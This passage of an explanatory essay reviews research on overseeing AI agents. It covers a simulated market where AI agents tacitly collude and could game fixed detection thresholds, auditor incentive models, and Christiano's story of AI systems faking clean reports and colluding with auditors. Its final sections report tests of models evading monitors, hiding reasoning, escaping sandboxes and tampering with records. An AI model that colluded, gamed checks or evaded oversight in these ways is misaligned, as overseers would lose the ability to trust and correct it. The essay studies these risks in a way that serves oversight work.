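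The proof that agents will comply has another gap. It sets the penalty higher than the gain from breaking the rule, but deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which the proof omits. The team included that chance when it tested the idea.

### Two firms and two products

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run competing firms in a simulated Cournot market. In this type of market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

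Suppose firms A and B can both make lamps and clocks. The price of each product in dollars is 100 minus half the number that the two firms make. A can make a lamp for $40 and a clock for $50, and B's costs are the reverse. These costs and prices come from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which the new experiment was designed to replicate.

If the firms compete, each chooses the quantities that earn it most, given what the other makes. But they can both earn more if A leaves clocks to B and B leaves lamps to A:

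| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps made by A | 46.7 | 60 |
| Lamps made by B | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of a lamp | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit of each firm from both products | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The clock market works the same way with the firms' roles reversed, so customers pay more for both products. The arrangement is fragile because B could add $200 to its profit by secretly making 20 lamps, which would lower the price of lamps to $60 and cost A $600. But A would notice and could retaliate by making clocks in the next round. Fear of retaliation can sustain such an arrangement even if the firms never communicate.

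The agents in the experiment couldn't send each other messages. Their job was to maximise profit, and they could see the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits and keep notes for themselves. The researchers used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

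- The agents had no rules.
- The agents' instructions included a written ban on collusion, with no penalty.
- The agents faced a rulebook with warnings, fines and suspensions, and received a notice of their standing every round.

The Oracle here was ordinary code with fixed thresholds and used no AI model. It checked for firms that changed their output together, output that stayed suspiciously similar, and signs that firms had divided the market. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%.

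To measure collusion, the researchers squared each firm's share of a product's output and added the squares, which is a standard index of concentration. In the example, competition gives A about 64% of the lamps and B about 36%, so the index is

0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54.

In a fully divided market, the first measure is 1, which is 86% above the competitive level. A run more than 80% above that level went into the worst of five categories, numbered 0 to 4. The category also depended on a second measure, how far each firm specialised in one product.

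| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average category | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in category 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in category 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference. For GPT-5 Mini, the average category was worse with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The enforced rulebook lowered the average for all six pairs.

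The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents did not simply read the rules and obey them. They seem to have changed their behavior after penalties, unlike the main offender in the simulated town. The agents' goal was profit, and the fines set it back, as Arbel and colleagues' condition requires, so the setting was nearly ideal for deterrence.

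Even then, detection had to be reliable. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which cancels the gain only if the firm expects to pay it in at least

$356 ÷ $630 ≈ 57%

of rounds. For a fine of the whole $1,800, 20% is enough.

### What the market experiment leaves open

Unlike the written ban, the enforced rulebook included both fines and notices to the agents every round about their standing and how to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from the notices. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, would have shown whether it did.

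A bigger problem is that the Oracle used concentration and specialisation to decide whether to open a case, and the researchers used the same two measures to judge whether collusion had fallen. Agents that learned to keep both measures low would look competitive even if customers got no better deal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines account for some of that.

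A divided market isn't always bad for customers either. In the 2024 experiment, firms often made about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. With the price rule above, 85 lamps would sell for $57.50 each, less than under ordinary competition. Firms naturally specialise in what they make most cheaply, and a regulator that fines them for it could raise prices.

The market was also very simple, with two firms and no messages between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to repeat the test with more firms that can communicate. The Oracle had perfect evidence because quantities were public, whereas an agent on the open internet leaves scattered records or none. The experiment does show that enforcement can change the behaviour of AI agents when a ban alone doesn't. But the team was testing its own proposal, so others need to repeat the result.

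### Giving the auditor a reason to look

Unlike the Oracle, which was plain code, an AI model that has learned to audit other models might have a reason to neglect its job, because checking takes effort and can produce false alarms. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that solves problems and a second model that can audit its answers, and treats both as responding to rewards.

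With invented numbers, suppose the auditor gets 10 points for catching a bad answer, pays 1 point for each audit and loses 5 for a false alarm. The solver gains 2 points from a bad answer that looks convincing, and loses 10 if the auditor catches it. In the paper's model, neither can do better by changing its behaviour when

- the solver gives good answers (10 − 1) ÷ (10 + 5) = 60% of the time, and
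- the auditor checks 2 ÷ 10 = 20% of answers.

Doubling the solver's penalty to 20 points leaves the share of good answers at 60%. Less checking is now enough to keep the solver equally honest, so the auditor checks less, and the share of audits falls to 2 ÷ 20 = 10%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises the share of good answers to (20 − 1) ÷ (20 + 5) = 76%.

Real models don't settle neatly at such a balance, because they learn gradually and each keeps reacting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. They tested this on programming problems, with a fairly small model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote code or declined, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the code to fail. A third program chose among eight sets of rewards, based on which had worked best so far.

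With changing rewards, the share of problems for which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. On 400 new problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with a simple fixed reward. This was partly because it declined more often, and it solved fewer of the new problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain some of the difference.

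These rewards change the models themselves, so the method is partly technical alignment, and a regulator couldn't apply it to a company's models from outside. But the underlying problem affects any auditor, human or AI, that is rewarded for finding faults, because the auditor has less reason to look the better the audited system behaves or appears to behave. Mitchell and colleagues' idea of planting known errors for human reviewers might also help AI auditors, since they would always have something to find.

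Adding auditors brings other problems. Each auditor may leave the work to the others, or several may repeat one auditor's false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues propose rewarding only complaints that add useful information, but concede that it may be hard to tell which ones do.

### Christiano's story

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined what might happen if a society kept adding auditors for years. AI systems run factories, manage investments, and design weapons and other AI systems, and the economy booms. At first people understand what is going on, but soon they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge the systems by results. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and cities survive simulated wars.

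In one accident, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter without any real revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising systems when fraud comes to light later, checking the auditors, and installing more cameras and sensors. When criminals start attacking with drones that nobody can trace, new rules make the attacks traceable and the streets are safe again.

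Each repair works, but AI systems build and run more and more of the protection, until nobody understands the regulations, the treaties or the sensors. Some AI watchdogs always report that everything is fine. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a danger but can't explain it in a way people understand, and people stop listening to the warnings. In the end the systems that detect problems fail completely, and people are dead or powerless while every report and indicator still looks perfect.

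Christiano did not offer this story as his main forecast. He made alignment somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and put the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. Most of the AI systems do what their training rewarded, which was to make sure that nothing looked wrong, and have no secret plan. He also describes a variant in which AI systems behave well only to gain power for later. That variant would probably fail sooner and offer more technical solutions, but better sensors would help less.

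### Where the story could break

The scenario depends on people losing the ability to judge the work itself. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives several reasons to expect this. AI systems are numerous, think quickly and have seen far more data about their field than any person. Today, people have to understand a field fairly well to set up an AI system in it, but AI may take over that job too.

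Some work stays easy to check however strange it gets. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof that no mathematician can follow, and engineers can test whether a bridge holds a given weight. But there is no such test for whether an investment plan is wise or a defence system will obey orders in a war, so the story is more convincing for work of this kind.

This kind of failure also depends on a difference between preventing harm and preventing reports of harm. For a long time, the easiest way for a system to avoid bad reports is to do no harm. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to run a factory safely and $50 million to falsify every record of its accidents. An AI that runs the factory and aims to avoid bad reports will run it safely. If AI systems later take over the inspections too, and the cost of falsifying the records falls to $1 million, an AI with the same goal will falsify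 them instead. People would see perfect reports in both periods. A mild version of this happened with GPT-4o, when flattery became an easier way to get a thumbs-up than good advice.

Christiano's account of the watchdogs is harder to dismiss. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance of serious danger. A sceptical watchdog raises an alarm in 99% of dangerous situations but also in 95% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is

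(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.4%.

People can then reasonably ignore the alarm, even though the watchdog nearly always sounds it when there is danger. People could test watchdogs on planted problems and keep those that can tell danger from safety. This works while people can plant realistic problems, which again requires them to understand the work.

No one in Christiano's story shuts the systems down, because a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. AI companies face the same problem over releases. But the governments in the story do agree to treaties on the worst uses of weapons, and it isn't obvious why they couldn't also agree to slow down. One answer is that a slowdown would mean giving up the boom, while the treaties require little sacrifice.

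The ending depends on many AI systems failing together, even though rival companies and countries run them. The systems could do this without being allies if training has given them all the goal of getting clean reports, because a world in which every report is clean would meet that goal for all of them. This shared blind spot seems to be the least certain part of the story. Today's models share training methods and many errors, but nobody knows whether they would share such a goal.

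Christiano's story takes about three years to get from a slightly strange world to the end, which he thought was a bit fast. He guessed it would take between three and thirty years, and he considered a slower version much less frightening because people would have longer to solve the problems. He also suspected that a real society would be less competent and unified than the one in the story, in which case fraud and theft by AI systems might get out of hand much earlier and in a way everyone could see.

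### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system deceives anyone. Governments and companies serve people partly because laws and customers require it, but also because they need people's work. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government funded by taxes needs citizens who earn money. If AI does the work, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, even if people keep their votes.

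States that depend on oil revenue give an idea of what might follow. Some treat their citizens badly, since they receive that revenue whether or not the citizens are content. Norway has stayed democratic and shares its oil wealth widely, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work as nurses, soldiers and engineers.

On this argument, it matters who writes the public rulebook, because enforcement holds agents to the rules no matter who benefits. If companies that no longer need workers write the rules, with help from AI lobbyists, the agents could obey every rule while most people get poorer. Hanson's retirees would face the same risk, because they would own property but have no work to withhold. Unemployment is low in 2026, so most people can still withhold their work and are in a better position to set the rules now than they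 may be later.

### Rivals, informers and simple checkers

One reply to Christiano is to use many different monitors, so that they don't all miss the same thing. But earlier evidence suggests that buying models from different companies provides less independence than one might hope, and the market experiment supports this. Without rules, pairs of models from different developers had an average collusion category of 3.2, about the same as the 3.0 for pairs of identical models.

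Giving monitors different evidence may help more. Hugging Face discovered the July attack from its own computers' records, which didn't depend on OpenAI's monitors. In Christiano's story, a bank's payment records and a physical inspection would be harder to falsify together than two reports based on the same cameras. This protection lasts only while separate people or systems control the two sources.

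Another reply is to reward AI systems for exposing one another. Competition authorities already do something similar. In the United States, the first company to report its cartel can escape criminal prosecution, so every member has to worry that another will report first. The same worry could break up a conspiracy of AI systems if each cared enough about the reward.

The difficulty is judging the accusations. Suppose an informer gets 10 points for a true accusation and loses 5 for a false one. It will then accuse another system only if it thinks the chance of guilt is above one third, which is reasonable. But if the judge can't understand the evidence and upholds half of all accusations at random, every accusation is worth

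(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 5) = 2.5 points

on average, and it pays to accuse everyone. The result would be much like Christiano's sceptical watchdogs. An informer helps most when it can point to something a person can check, such as a missing payment.

Simple checkers avoid part of this problem. Plain code, or an older and weaker AI model, is less likely to have goals of its own or the ability to pursue them secretly. The Oracle in the market experiment was such a checker, and it worked because collusion showed up in a few numbers. But simple code can't determine whether an agent's advice is honest. A weak model may not understand what a stronger one is doing, though it has a much better chance if the stronger model writes its reasoning in plain language.

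### How readable the reasoning remains

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which outsiders can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. Written reasoning helps a great deal, because a monitor can read what an agent plans before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) calls this a promising but fragile opportunity and urges developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, describes how oversight could get harder.

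By December some of this had happened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on pre-release tests of models.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little about tasks it can do without writing out the steps. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

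AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all runs. AISI tested a version from before release, with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every case that needed the most complicated actions.

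These tests measure what models can do when asked, and AISI has no figures on how often models hide things in normal use. Some evidence from practice is reassuring. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken monitoring, but that they reasoned about it openly and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. But OpenAI also found that agents wrote much less once they knew they were being monitored.

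OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what affects two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

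Many of the changes that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor are ordinary ways to make the model more capable. A developer that has been grading a model's written reasoning by mistake can stop, but it won't willingly make its models worse at predicting text so that they are easier to monitor. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly chosen rewards as another cause, which developers may find easier to correct.

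OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, and later research may show that one is worse than the other. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six tests of monitorability. The link between a model's control over its reasoning and how well a monitor could read that reasoning depended on the choice of tests. A model that can hide its reasoning on request may still be fairly easy to monitor the rest of the time.

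AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but according to 凤凰网 its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to track the decline. It divides monitoring into five successive conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and suggests an indicator for each. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Similar indicators could have helped the people in Christiano's story, who counted reports of trouble but had no way to measure whether new problems would still be reported.
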